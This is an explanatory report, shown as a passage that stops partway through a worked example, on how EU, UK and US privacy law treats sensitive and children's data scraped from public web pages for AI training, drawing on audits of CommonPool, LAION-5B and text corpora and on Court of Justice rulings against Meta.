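# Sensitive and children's data that is already online: how privacy law applies to it

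## How the law protects sensitive and children's data

Data protection laws govern what companies and public bodies may do with information about people. Most set stricter rules for facts whose misuse can do particular harm, such as a diagnosis, a religion or a sexual orientation, and many have special rules for children. These rules are easiest to apply when somebody hands the data over directly, as a patient does at a clinic. But much sensitive information is on public web pages, where search engines and the developers of face databases and AI models can copy it without asking anyone.

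Suppose a parent keeps a public blog about raising a seven-year-old daughter. One post gives the girl's full name, shows her face in a photograph and explains that she has epilepsy. The parent wrote it to reach other families dealing with the condition. Months later, a crawler, a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds, copies the post for a company assembling a training set for an AI model. Which rules bind the company?

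Most generative AI is trained on data scraped from the web. After a crawler collects the pages, software extracts the text and pictures from their code and filters out duplicates and poor material. The company stores what remains in a uniform format and trains its model on it. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, lists personal blogs among the usual sources of this data.

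### Public pages under the GDPR

If the family lives in the European Union (EU), the starting point is the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It applies to a company that handles data in the context of the activities of its EU establishment, wherever its servers are. It also applies to a company with no EU establishment if the processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU or to monitoring their behaviour there.

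The rules cover personal data, which is any information about an identified or identifiable living person, and they apply to nearly any use of it, including collection and storage. Most of the duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A company that runs its own crawler is the controller. In the EDPB's view, a company that hires a scraping firm and tells it what to collect is generally the controller too. If a developer instead obtains a finished dataset, the developer is responsible for its own use of the data and the scraper is responsible for the scraping.

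Nothing in the GDPR exempts data merely because they are already public. Article 2 lists the activities that fall outside the law, among them policing and purely personal or household activity, and copying public pages is not on the list. Article 14 points the same way. A controller that obtained data from somewhere other than the person concerned must tell that person where the data came from, and whether the source was publicly accessible. (The controller need not write to everyone individually if that would take disproportionate effort, but it must then at least publish the information.)

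The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered web pages very like the blog post in its 2003 *Lindqvist* judgment, under the directive that preceded the GDPR. Mrs Lindqvist, who prepared people for Communion in a Swedish parish, had set up the pages at home in 1998 for the parishioners. According to the case summary on the legal portal InterLex, they described 18 of her colleagues in a mildly humorous tone, and mentioned that one colleague, who had hurt her foot, was working reduced hours for health reasons. A Swedish court fined Mrs Lindqvist 4,000 kronor, about €450. The court held that naming people on a web page counts as processing personal data, and that mentioning someone's state of health counts as processing health data. Since this covers even an injured foot, it plainly covers a child's epilepsy too.

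The exemption for household activity did not apply to Mrs Lindqvist because an unlimited public could read her pages. The same reasoning fits the GDPR's version of the exemption, according to Thomas Helbing's note on the case, *CJEU, judgment of 6 November 2003, C-101/01, Lindqvist*. So the parent may well have GDPR duties too, at least if the blog is open to everyone. The company certainly does, since the exemption covers only natural persons in their private lives.

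### A legal basis, and for some data a derogation

A controller needs a legal basis for any processing. Article 6 lists six: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interest. The company has no contract with the girl and no public task. It is unlikely to have consent either, because a scraper has no relationship with the people on the pages and usually no way to ask them. The EDPB adds that publishing something on an open page does not amount to consent to scraping, and neither does the absence of a robots.txt file, which site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away.

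The remaining legal basis is legitimate interest, in Article 6(1)(f). The company must have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. It must need the personal data to pursue that interest, with no equally effective and less intrusive alternative. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the company's interest. This last condition depends largely on what people can reasonably expect. The EDPB's rule of thumb is that people are more likely to expect reuse of data they made public themselves. Here the parent made the data public, and the girl may not know the blog exists.

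For some data a legal basis is not enough. Article 9(1) prohibits the processing of special categories of personal data, which are:

- data that reveal someone's race or ethnic origin, political views, religion or philosophical convictions, or membership of a trade union
- genetic data
- biometric data, where the purpose is to identify a particular person
- data concerning health
- data concerning a person's sex life or sexual orientation

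The GDPR's list of sensitive data is closed. Bank details and location data are private but not on it, and criminal convictions have a separate rule in Article 10. The listed categories are broad, however. Recital 35 treats information about a disease, a disability or the risk of a disease as health data whatever its source, so both a parent's account of a seizure and a neurologist's report count.

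Article 9(2) lists ten exceptions to the ban. Most concern employers, hospitals, courts or public health, and a private company that collects web pages can realistically invoke four of them.

Explicit consent must cover specified purposes, and it faces the same practical obstacle as ordinary consent. The exception for data manifestly made public covers what the person concerned has clearly and deliberately published, a test the Court of Justice has developed in litigation against Meta. The data must be made public "by the data subject", who here is the girl, but her parent published the post. The text leaves open whether a parent can do this on a child's behalf.

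A company cannot rely on the exception for substantial public interest just because it believes its product will benefit everyone. The exception requires an EU or national law that serves such an interest, is proportionate to it and contains safeguards. The exception for scientific research and statistics also depends on EU or national law, so a developer that describes its training run as research still has to find a law that allows it.

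None of the ten is equivalent to legitimate interest, and much of the dispute over scraped data follows from this. A company may be able to justify copying the girl's name by weighing its interests against hers, but it cannot justify copying her diagnosis that way, however strong its interest or careful its safeguards.

A company that relies on an Article 9 derogation to process health data must also have a lawful basis under Article 6. The Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023 in case C-667/21, a German dispute about a medical service that had assessed one of its own employees. According to the data-law site datenrecht.ch, both articles apply because Article 6 is an exhaustive list of the cases in which processing is lawful. The EDPB applies the same double requirement to scraping, but concedes that a company often cannot tell whether a page holds special categories of data until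 it has copied the page, and by then the processing has already happened.

### When a photograph becomes biometric data

A photograph of someone's face online does not automatically belong to a special category of data under the GDPR. Biometric data are on the Article 9 list, and the definition in Article 4(14) gives "facial images" as an example. But the definition covers only data that result from specific technical processing and that allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. Under Recital 51, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles and guide their interpretation, photographs should not "systematically" count as special categories, because they meet the definition of biometric data only when someone processes them by such technical means.

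The girl's picture is ordinary personal data on the blog and when the crawler saves a copy. If a face-search company then runs the picture through software that measures her face, the software turns the measurements into a template, a string of numbers that the company can compare with other faces. The template is biometric data, and because the company makes it to identify people, Article 9(1) prohibits this processing unless a derogation applies.

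Training an image generator on the photograph is a harder case. Training is also technical processing, but Article 9(1) covers biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone, and the developer is not trying to identify anybody. On that wording, training would not bring the photograph into the biometric category. The photograph could still fall into another category because of what it shows, for instance a child in a hospital bed beneath a headline that names her illness.

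### What the GDPR adds for children

Children's data are not a special category under the GDPR, because Article 9(1) does not mention age. If a parent's post describes only a girl's birthday party, a company that collects it needs a legal basis but no derogation from Article 9. The GDPR's protections for children are scattered across several provisions, most of which have little to do with crawlers.

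Recital 38 sets out the general principle that children merit specific protection because they may be less aware of the risks and of their rights. This protection should apply in particular to marketing, building user profiles, and collecting data through services offered directly to a child.

Article 8 deals with the last of these. Where an online service aimed directly at children relies on consent, a child can consent alone from the age of 16, and below that age a parent must give or authorise the consent. Each country may lower the limit, though not below 13. According to *Digital Age of Consent under the GDPR*, a guide by the compliance firm GDPRLocal, ten jurisdictions across the EU and the UK kept 16, nine chose 13 and the rest chose 14 or 15. Article 8 does not apply to the blog post, because the company is not offering the girl a service or relying on consent.

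The right to erasure has a similar limit. Article 17(1)(f) lets people demand the deletion of data that a company collected in connection with the services described in Article 8, and Recital 65 confirms that they keep this right as adults. At twenty, the girl could use this provision against a social network she joined at twelve, but she would need a different ground in Article 17 against the company that copied the blog. She could argue that the copying was unlawful from the start, or she could object under Article 21, and the company would then have to stop processing her data unless it showed compelling grounds that override her interests. Even if her demand succeeded, the company might already have trained a model on the data, and the EDPB acknowledges that removing personal data from a trained model is difficult.

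Article 6(1)(f) does apply to the crawler. It requires the controller to weigh the interests of the people concerned, "in particular where the data subject is a child". The EDPB's draft builds on this wording, saying that processing is more intrusive when the data are about minors and that being a minor affects what a person can be assumed to expect. The draft also recommends that companies exclude websites used mainly by minors. That filter would probably miss the blog, whose author and readers are adults.

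Oddly, the girl's epilepsy gives her more protection than her age does. The law bans processing data about her diagnosis, with a short list of exceptions. Her age counts in her favor when her interests are weighed against the company's, but the company makes the initial assessment.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, and the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* retains the two steps of Articles 6 and 9. The EU's version may soon change. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed on their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Lexie White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament were the next stage. The rules described here stand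 until the two institutions adopt a text.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy statute. Congress has considered three major privacy bills since 2022, and none has passed. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) describes a repeated dispute over whether a national law should displace stronger state laws, such as Illinois's biometric data law. The latest bill, the SECURE Data Act, reached a House subcommittee hearing in June 2026, where the parties split on that question. Federal law does protect children online through the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which governs services that collect data from children under 13.

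The states have filled part of the gap. California passed the first broad consumer privacy law in 2018, and 23 states now have one, according to a November count by CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies that would prefer a single national standard. Four of these laws passed this year and have not yet taken effect. Oklahoma's and Louisiana's take effect on 1 January 2027, Alabama's in May 2027 and Vermont's in 2028. The other 27 states have no comprehensive law.

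The privacy scholar Daniel Solove (2026), in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, finds that these laws have more similarities than differences. All of them apply to out-of-state companies that collect data about the state's residents. Most exempt small businesses, and many exempt nonprofits and universities. The nonprofit exemption matters for web scraping because nonprofits run some of the large crawls. The GDPR has no comparable size threshold or nonprofit exemption.

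Each state also has its own list of sensitive data, and these lists change. Delaware's will grow on 1 January 2027 to include neural data, certain financial-account details and inferences that reveal a sensitive trait, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026). On the same day, Delaware's law will begin to cover companies that handle the data of 10,000 consumers, down from 35,000. Such financial details would be ordinary personal data in Europe. A more important difference for the blog post is that the state statutes exclude publicly available information, which each state defines in its own way. Depending on where the family lives, the girl's diagnosis may be sensitive data that a company needs consent to use, or it may fall outside the statute because her parent posted it.

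## What an audit found in a web-scraped dataset

The girl with epilepsy is an invented example, but researchers have found a very similar case in a real training set. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, examined part of DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images. One image showed a child lying unconscious in a hospital bed, and the caption gave the child's full name and medical condition. The auditors disguised the details of every case they described. Samples like this often came from news sites and blogs, where a parent may well have agreed to publication in the article but not to use in a training set.

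CommonPool matters partly because outsiders can inspect it, while most companies do not disclose what they train on. It is also popular. By the time of the audit, users had downloaded it and its smaller versions more than 2.2 million times.

### How the auditors drew their sample

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues built CommonPool, the dataset introduced in *DataComp* (2023), from the 2014 to 2022 snapshots of Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the web. They extracted 88 billion pairs, each made up of an image's address and its alt text, the short description a site attaches to a picture for people who cannot see it. They tried to download about 40 billion of the images and got 16.8 billion. Automatic filters for sexual and abusive content removed about 19% of these. The curators then discarded near-copies of images used in standard tests and drew 12.8 billion pairs at random from the remainder.

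CommonPool is a table of web addresses, captions and technical data. It does not include the images themselves, but it comes with a script that downloads them.

The full dataset has 12.8 billion images, too many to inspect, so Hong and colleagues used the smallest official version, a random 0.1% sample of 12.8 million image-caption pairs. They downloaded it in April 2025 and ran software that reads the text inside pictures. They then searched that text and the captions using keywords and Presidio, a Microsoft tool that detects names, identity numbers and similar items. Presidio raises many false alarms (it can mistake a random string of digits for a bank account number), so the auditors checked the flagged samples by eye and counted only those they could confirm.

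To count résumés, for example, the auditors started with a keyword search, which turned up 3,770 candidate images. Of these, 3,634 were still available, and 805 showed a legible résumé that was not an obvious fake. The auditors then looked for each person online and kept a résumé only if a LinkedIn profile, a news article or a similar page matched it on at least three details, such as a job title or a university, which left 168. Since the sample is a thousandth of the dataset, the best estimate for the whole dataset is 168,000, and sampling error gives a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The figure of "at least 136,000" is the bottom of that range.

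Even the top of the range is probably too low. The auditors excluded anyone without a visible online profile, the search missed résumés without the right keywords, and 21.4% of the images in the sample could no longer be downloaded.

### What the sample contained

The auditors found credit cards with the holder's name and security code, driver's licences, passports, social security numbers, and birth certificates, most of which belonged to celebrities. One social security number appeared in a military document. They traced it to a social media account in the same person's name, but CommonPool had picked up a copy from a different image-hosting site, so deleting the original post would not have removed the copy.

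The audit also found data closer to the categories in Article 9 of the GDPR, which does not list card numbers. Some résumés disclosed a disability, a religion or an ethnic origin. Some also contained other people's data, including the birth dates of the applicant's children and contact details for referees, who had not uploaded anything. In 142 samples, a full name appeared alongside the person's race, religion or sexual orientation. Many of these people were public figures, and some had told a journalist about themselves. However, 22 samples concerned sexual orientation, and one of those was about a high school student.

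The auditors also searched for images from websites that industry schemes certify as COPPA-compliant. They found 315, of which only 14 showed a child's face. Images from a wider set of child-friendly sites mainly showed toys and cartoons. The auditors found the birth certificates, the passport and the hospital photograph through a keyword search, often on news sites and blogs. This suggests that a crawler that skips websites made for children, as the EDPB's draft recommends, would still collect much of the most serious material.

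Faces were by far the largest category. The curators had run a face detector over the images so that the download script could blur every detected face. To test this, Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. Rekognition detected a face in 1,445 images where the curators' detector had found none. The auditors checked these by hand and found 854 real human faces. The others were drawings or false alarms. At that rate, the full dataset would contain between 100 and 119 million images with real faces that the curators' detector missed.

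Most of these faces covered fewer than 400 pixels (a 20-by-20 square) and would be hard to recognise. But many were clear. Of the 854 faces, 52 came with a name and 48 unmistakably belonged to a child under 13. Scaling up the 48 in the same way gives about six million unblurred images of young children.

Some pictures revealed where people had been, because cameras can store the place and time of a photograph in the image file and the download script saves this information too. About 102,000 images in the sample had a location tag. The auditors re-read 5,000 of these tags and found exact coordinates in 28.6% of them. About 6% of those images also held a full name.

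### Why the safeguards fell short

The curators had already written in the datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made, that sensitive data was "highly likely" to be present. They had taken several measures against it, but each had a gap.

The curators had already published enough figures to estimate the size of the problem. Gadre and colleagues had tested the face detector on 3,293 images. Its precision was 75.87%, so about three in four of the images it flagged contained a face. Its recall was 90.53%, so it found every clearly visible face in about nine out of ten images that had any. Recall is the important number for privacy, because blurring something that isn't a face does no harm. The detector was right on 93.87% of all the test images. These three figures imply that it missed at least one clearly visible face in roughly 50 of them, or 1.5%. At that rate, it would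 miss faces in around 190 million of 12.8 billion images. The audit's figure of 100 million is lower mainly because it counted only images where the detector had found no face at all.

Rekognition did better in the same test, with a recall of 93.75%, but it would still have missed more than a hundred million images. The auditors suspect that the curators chose the weaker detector because it was fast and free.

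Users can also switch off the face blurring, which the script applies by default as it downloads the images. The table lists the position of every detected face, so someone who wanted faces could use it to extract them. The curators ran no tool to remove names or identity numbers from the captions, so a blurred photograph could still have the person's name in its caption.

An advantage of publishing links instead of images is that images deleted from the web drop out of later downloads. But their captions stay in the table, and everyone who downloaded the images earlier still has them. Of the links that failed in April 2025, 19% failed because the server refused permission. One website with about 50 million images, or 0.4% of CommonPool, now shows a login page. Nobody can tell whether the login was there when the curators collected the images. Hong and colleagues use cases like this to argue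 that indiscriminate scraping cannot satisfy the definitions of publicly available information in US state law.

Hugging Face, which hosts the table, offers a search and opt-out tool, and the curators accept removal requests through a web form. But people will only search if they suspect they are in the dataset, and the people in the résumés had no reason to suspect it. Deleting a row also does not remove it from copies that others have already made.

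CommonPool's curators stated that they respected robots.txt files, and Common Crawl does follow them. However, many owners began to restrict AI crawlers only in 2023, after the last snapshot in CommonPool. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) describes earlier research that tracked the growth of such restrictions, both in robots.txt and in terms of service. The download script could check the current rules, because it visits each site again, but Hong and colleagues found that it ignores robots.txt and obeys only tags attached to individual images. An owner who had closed a whole site to crawlers would therefore also have to tag every image on it to prevent the script from downloading them.

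### The medical photographs in LAION-5B

The best-known case of sensitive data in a training set involves LAION-5B, CommonPool's predecessor. LAION-5B is a table of about five billion image links and captions that LAION, a German nonprofit, compiled from Common Crawl. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

In September 2022 a Californian artist who goes by Lapine uploaded a recent photograph of herself to a website that searches LAION-5B for similar pictures. According to Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022), the search returned two before-and-after photographs that her surgeon had taken in 2013. Lapine has a rare genetic condition, and she had signed a form that allowed the surgeon to use the pictures only privately. He died in 2018, and she suspects somebody took them from his files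 and that they ended up on a public website, where a crawler collected them. The reporters confirmed that the pictures were in the dataset and found thousands of similar patient photographs. Anyone could find such images by searching for the name of a disease, according to The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample*.

A friend of Lapine's asked on LAION's chat server how to get the pictures removed. Romain Beaumont, a LAION engineer who later co-wrote the DataComp paper, replied that the best way was to ask the hosting website to take them down. "We are not hosting any of these images," he wrote. When someone asked about the copy held by Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, he suggested making a list of unwanted links that developers could choose to exclude.

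Beaumont was right that if LAION deletes a link, the picture stays online for the next crawler, whereas taking it down at the source stops future copying. But he left out that LAION had collected the link and passed it on to developers, and under the GDPR a scraper is responsible for its own scraping. It is also hard to see how Lapine could have fully followed his advice, since the surgeon was dead and other sites may have had copies.

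LAION had a removal form for GDPR requests, but only European citizens could use it, and only for photographs that the dataset linked to a name. Lapine was in California and her pictures carried no name, so she met neither condition. The restriction to Europeans looks legally doubtful, because the GDPR applies to an organisation established in the EU whatever the nationality of the people in its data. The name requirement is also doubtful, because Lapine found her pictures using only a photograph of her face.

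### The case for publishing such datasets

Ars Technica asked Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, about the case. He had argued that open datasets are more ethical than closed ones, and replied that with closed models "we have no idea what those datasets are". Gadre and colleagues similarly argue that because the image-text datasets behind many leading models are secret, researchers cannot tell which choices of data make a model better or worse. CommonPool gave researchers the same raw data on which to compare ways of filtering. For example, a stricter selection of 1.4 billion pairs produced a better model than the full 12.8 billion. The curators also hoped that others would use the pool to develop better safety filters, which requires data that still contain problems.

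Hong and colleagues could find the résumés only because the curators had published the table. A secret dataset scraped from the same web presumably holds much the same material. The auditors worry that work like theirs may encourage companies to disclose even less.

Still, openness also spreads the data. The curators described CommonPool as a research artifact and called it "incredibly irresponsible" to build widely used products on it, but they released the table under a licence that allows commercial use. They had seen what happened to LAION-5B, whose creators had also warned against using it in finished products without careful checks. Their experiments suggest that a small release, containing far fewer people, could have supported a good part of the research, because filters that did well on a small pool generally did well on larger ones.

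### Counts from text corpora

Language models train mostly on text, for which the evidence is patchier and often covers only the kinds of data that a computer can easily recognise. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, searched the Pile, a public corpus of 383 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), for e-mail addresses, IP addresses and North American phone numbers. They checked a sample of the hits by hand and used the error rate to correct the totals. They estimated that the Pile contained 12.6 million e-mail addresses, 4.4 million IP addresses and about 280,000 phone numbers. More than three in four of the phone number hits were something else.

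They also tested whether models repeat such details. They gave Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, the text that came just before each of 483 verified items. The largest model they tested reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest 2.7%.

Newer corpora do better on e-mail addresses. FineWeb2, which draws on Common Crawl and covers more than a thousand languages, replaces them with placeholders. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) reports placeholders in 3.74% of the sampled Slovak documents and surviving addresses in 0.009%. Diagnoses are harder to mask because, unlike e-mail addresses, they have no fixed form. FineWeb2's pipeline masks only e-mail and public IP addresses, and names and phone numbers may remain, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a language model trained partly on the corpus.

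The closest thing to a count of legally sensitive text comes from Japan, whose privacy law lists specially protected facts, including medical history, disability and criminal record. Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026), in *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*, started with 2.61 million Japanese web texts. Software found people's names in 1.06 million of them. Two small language models then both classified 2,373 texts as sensitive, and a larger model confirmed 1,216 of these. Medical history (377) and disability (316) were the most common types. Another 65 texts concerned sexual orientation or gender identity, which the Japanese list leaves out but the GDPR covers at least in part.

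That is about 0.05% of the texts, or one in 2,100. At that rate, the full corpus of 184 million texts would contain about 86,000 of them. The true share is probably higher, because the method was built to avoid false alarms and skipped any text that identified a person by something other than a name. Nobody has measured how much higher it is.

### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a developer has 10 billion documents, of which 1%, or 100 million, contain sensitive data and the other 9.9 billion are harmless. The developer runs a filter that catches 99% of the sensitive documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, which would be very good performance. The filter still misses 1 million sensitive documents, and it discards 99 million harmless ones, as many as the sensitive documents it correctly removes.

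More generally, suppose a dataset has N documents and a share p of them are sensitive. A filter that catches a share r of the sensitive documents and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones will miss N × p × (1 − r) sensitive documents and discard N × (1 − p) × f harmless ones. For 10 billion documents, with r at 99% and f at 1%, the results depend on p as follows.

| Share of documents that are sensitive | Sensitive documents missed | Harmless documents discarded | Share of discarded documents that are sensitive |
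|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 million | 90 million | 92% |
| 1% | 1 million | 99 million | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 99.9 million | 9% |
| 0.05% | 50,000 | 100 million | 5% |

When sensitive documents are rarer, the filter misses fewer of them but still discards about 100 million harmless ones. If the share of sensitive documents were the same as in the Japanese corpus, 19 out of 20 discarded documents would be harmless.

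Real filters do worse than the one in the example. Minamoto and colleagues trained a classifier that scored above 95% on both precision and recall in tests where a tenth of the texts were sensitive. When they ran it on the real web texts and checked a sample of those it flagged, only about 46% contained sensitive personal data. Nearly all the rest discussed illness, crime or disability in general, without revealing such facts about an identifiable person. The classifier recognised the topic but could not reliably tell whether a text revealed something about a particular individual. As a result, the harmless documents that a filter discards are disproportionately about medicine and disability, and a developer may especially want a model to learn from these texts.

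A much larger language model was correct about 70% of the time, but running such a model on a whole corpus takes a lot of computing power. Even the trained classifier would have needed more than a month on eight graphics processors to go through the 184 million texts. A simpler program could go through them in a day on an ordinary eight-core processor, but only about 23% of what it flagged was sensitive.

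The researchers therefore suggest using a fast filter first, then a better model to check the documents it flags. In the example with 1% sensitive documents, the second model would read 198 million documents instead of 10 billion. If it had the same 99% and 1% rates, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first filter, the number of harmless documents discarded would fall from 99 million to about 1 million. The number of sensitive documents missed would double to about 2 million, because the second model would miss some that the first had caught.

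## When a person has made sensitive data public: two rulings against Meta

No filter removes every diagnosis or religious belief from a web-scraped corpus. To keep what remains, a developer covered by the GDPR needs an exception, and the one that seems to fit web pages best is Article 9(2)(e), which covers data the person has manifestly made public. In two judgments about Facebook, the Court of Justice has rejected the loose reading of this exception, under which anything on an open page would qualify.

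### What Facebook learned from other websites

In *Case C-252/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a dispute that had begun in competition law. Facebook is funded by advertising matched to each user, and Meta built the profiles for it partly from what people did elsewhere on the internet. Many websites and apps contained Meta's tools, such as a "Like" button or a Facebook login. Through these tools and cookies, Meta learned who had visited and linked the visit to that person's Facebook account. Users had to accept this to join, and they did so by clicking "Sign up".

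In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, decided that Meta was abusing its dominant position. It prohibited Meta from making this collection a condition of using Facebook in Germany and from processing the data without consent. Meta challenged the decision in the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf, which referred several questions to the Court of Justice. Among other things, it asked whether Meta was processing special categories of data when it recorded people's visits to gay dating sites, flirting apps, health websites or the websites of political parties and, if so, whether the visitors had made the data public themselves.

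On the first point, the Court of Justice held that Article 9(1) applies whenever the data allow someone to learn something in one of the categories it lists. A visit can be enough, even if the visitor types nothing in. The ban applies whether the information is right or wrong and whether it concerns the Facebook user or somebody else. It also applies whether or not the company was looking for such information, so a developer who crawls the web only to get a large amount of text is in the same position under Article 9(1) as one who collects diagnoses on purpose.

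### An explicit choice to reach the general public

The Court of Justice noted that the words "by the data subject" in the derogation exclude anything that one person publishes about another. It also held that courts must interpret the derogation strictly, because it is an exception to a prohibition. The derogation therefore applies only if the person intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to make the data accessible to the general public.

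Merely visiting a site does not meet this test. Someone who opens a dating site can expect its operator to know about the visit, and perhaps some of the operator's partners if the visitor has explicitly consented, but does not intend to make the visit public.

Pressing "Like" or "Share", logging in with a Facebook account and filling in a form are harder cases, because the audience varies. If the service lets users choose who sees this activity, they make the data manifestly public only if they clearly choose, with full knowledge of the facts, to show it to an unlimited number of people. If the service offers no such choice, the data is manifestly public only if users explicitly consent after the service has expressly told them that anyone with access to the site can see what they enter.

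Two people can therefore press the same button on the same political party's website, and only one of them may have made a political opinion public. The judgment does not deal with default settings, but its wording suggests that leaving them in place is not enough to make data public, since a user who has never opened the settings menu has hardly made a clear choice.

A crawler copies the text of a post, but the page rarely shows which setting the author selected or what the site had explained before the author published it. The lack of a password shows that anyone can read the page, but it is little evidence of what the author understood. Clearview AI, which built a face database from public photographs, has the same difficulty with the people in its pictures.

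### A remark at a panel discussion

The claimant in the second case, the Austrian privacy activist Maximilian Schrems, had clearly spoken in public, but he had never mentioned his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile, which he had had since 2008. He said he still regularly received advertisements and event invitations aimed at gay men, which Meta had based on an analysis of his interests. He also received an advertisement for a politician because Meta's systems had classed him as similar to other people who had "liked" her.

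Schrems sued Meta in Vienna. On 12 February 2019 he spoke at a panel discussion organised by the European Commission's office there, and he referred to his homosexuality to criticise how Meta processed data about it. Anyone could get a free ticket while seats lasted, and 189 people registered. The discussion was streamed live and later published as a podcast and on the Commission's YouTube channel, according to the press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024). The Austrian Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether his remark allowed Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation for personalised advertising.

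Rantos (2024), an advocate general at the Court of Justice, first gave the judges a non-binding opinion in *Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*. He split the derogation into two conditions, that the data are manifestly public and that the person concerned made them so. He thought Schrems probably met both, because a speaker at an event open to the press is at least fully aware of making a fact public, even if that is not the aim.

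Rantos also explained why the law lets people give up the protection. In his view, Article 9 exists to spare people the hostility or discrimination that can follow when others learn such facts. The person concerned is in the best position to judge that risk and may decide to accept it. (Meta had never relied on the derogation in the Austrian courts, so Rantos considered the question irrelevant to the dispute, but he answered it anyway.)

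The judges were more cautious. They thought Schrems might have manifestly made his orientation public, but left the Austrian court to check. He had spoken only to criticise Facebook, and this did not rule the possibility out, so a person's motive for publishing seems to matter little. But in *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the remark did not authorise Meta to process other data about his orientation, such as data from partner websites and apps. Passages that datenrecht.ch reproduces give two reasons. First, the derogation must be read strictly, which would be impossible if one public statement removed protection from all other data on the subject. Second, a person who discloses a fact has not consented to the processing of further data about it.

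Companies could not use even the remark itself for any purpose they liked. According to Rantos, publication turns specially protected data into ordinary personal data. A company still needs a legal basis under Article 6, a specified purpose and a need for the data. For example, the court held that a social network cannot use all the data it obtains for targeted advertising without any limit on time or type, because the principle of data minimisation allows a controller to use only what its purpose requires.

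If a corpus contains both a transcript of the panel and a blogger's speculation about Schrems's private life, the derogation may cover the transcript but cannot cover the speculation, although both are about the same subject. It is less clear whether the derogation covers a newspaper report on the panel, which a journalist wrote but which repeats only what Schrems had chosen to disclose. It would be odd if the derogation covered his words on YouTube but not the same words in a newspaper, but neither judgment settles the point.

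### Facts that someone can infer

The ruling on visits to dating sites is one of several in which the Court of Justice has extended the ban to facts that nobody stated. *OT* (C-184/20), decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of organisations receiving public money to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published part of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. Article 9 does not list partners' names, but a partner's name next to that of the person making the declaration can reveal that person's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing such names is processing special categories of data, because a reader can work out the protected fact by comparison or deduction.

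*Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), decided on the same day as *Schrems*, concerned a German pharmacist who sold pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon. The court held that the customers' names, delivery addresses and orders were health data, even where the medicine needed no prescription. It considered it enough that the medicine was probably for the customer, although customers sometimes buy medicine for a relative.

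But a loose connection with health is not always enough to make data count as health data, as became clearer in July 2026. In *Case C-474/24* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a complaint by four athletes against Austria's anti-doping bodies, which publish the names of athletes who break the rules, the length of their bans and the reasons. According to MLex's *Publishing doping data complies with data rules if proportionate, EU court says* (2026), the court did not regard doping data as necessarily health data. That is plausible, since an athlete can break the rules by possessing a banned substance, and a notice about possession need not reveal anything about the athlete's body.

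The cases on inference mean that searching for disease names is not enough to clean a corpus of sensitive data. A wedding announcement with two men's names, a list of donors to a mosque and a thank-you note to the staff of a dialysis ward can each reveal information covered by Article 9 without stating it.

### One protected item in a block of data

One paragraph of the Bundeskartellamt judgment could matter more to AI developers than the rest of it. In that paragraph, the Court of Justice said that when a company collects data "en bloc" and cannot separate the items at the time of collection, processing the whole set is prohibited if it contains at least one item from the special categories and no derogation applies.

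Any web crawl large enough to be useful will contain such an item. If a share p of pages reveal a protected fact, and the pages are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of n pages reveals one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the rate found in the Japanese corpus, about one text in 2,100, a collection of 1,000 pages has a 38% chance of containing at least one sensitive text, and a collection of 10,000 pages, far smaller than training corpora with billions of pages, has a 99% chance.

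Developers can argue that the rule does not fit them because a crawler requests pages one at a time and can skip whole sites, so it is technically able to separate them. The ban would then cover only the pages with protected facts, and the developer could keep the others. The opposing argument is that, as the EDPB concedes, a company often learns what a page contains only by copying it. If the company cannot tell the pages apart when it collects them, it cannot separate them either, and the crawl looks much like collection in a block.

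The facts also differ, because Meta linked each visit to a named account, whereas a developer of a language model usually has no file on any individual. A court might therefore read the paragraph narrowly, although under the same judgment the ban applies whatever the purpose of the processing. Deleting the protected pages before training would improve a developer's legal position on the training, but on the strict reading the original collection would still have been unlawful.

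### Four pages put to the test

**A politician's manifesto.** A candidate for parliament posts her manifesto on her own website under her own name. It reveals her political opinions, and she wants as many people as possible to read it, so the derogation applies. It covers the views she published, but not a stranger's guess about her religion on another site, which is separate data under *Schrems*, or the opinions of a volunteer she names in the acknowledgements.

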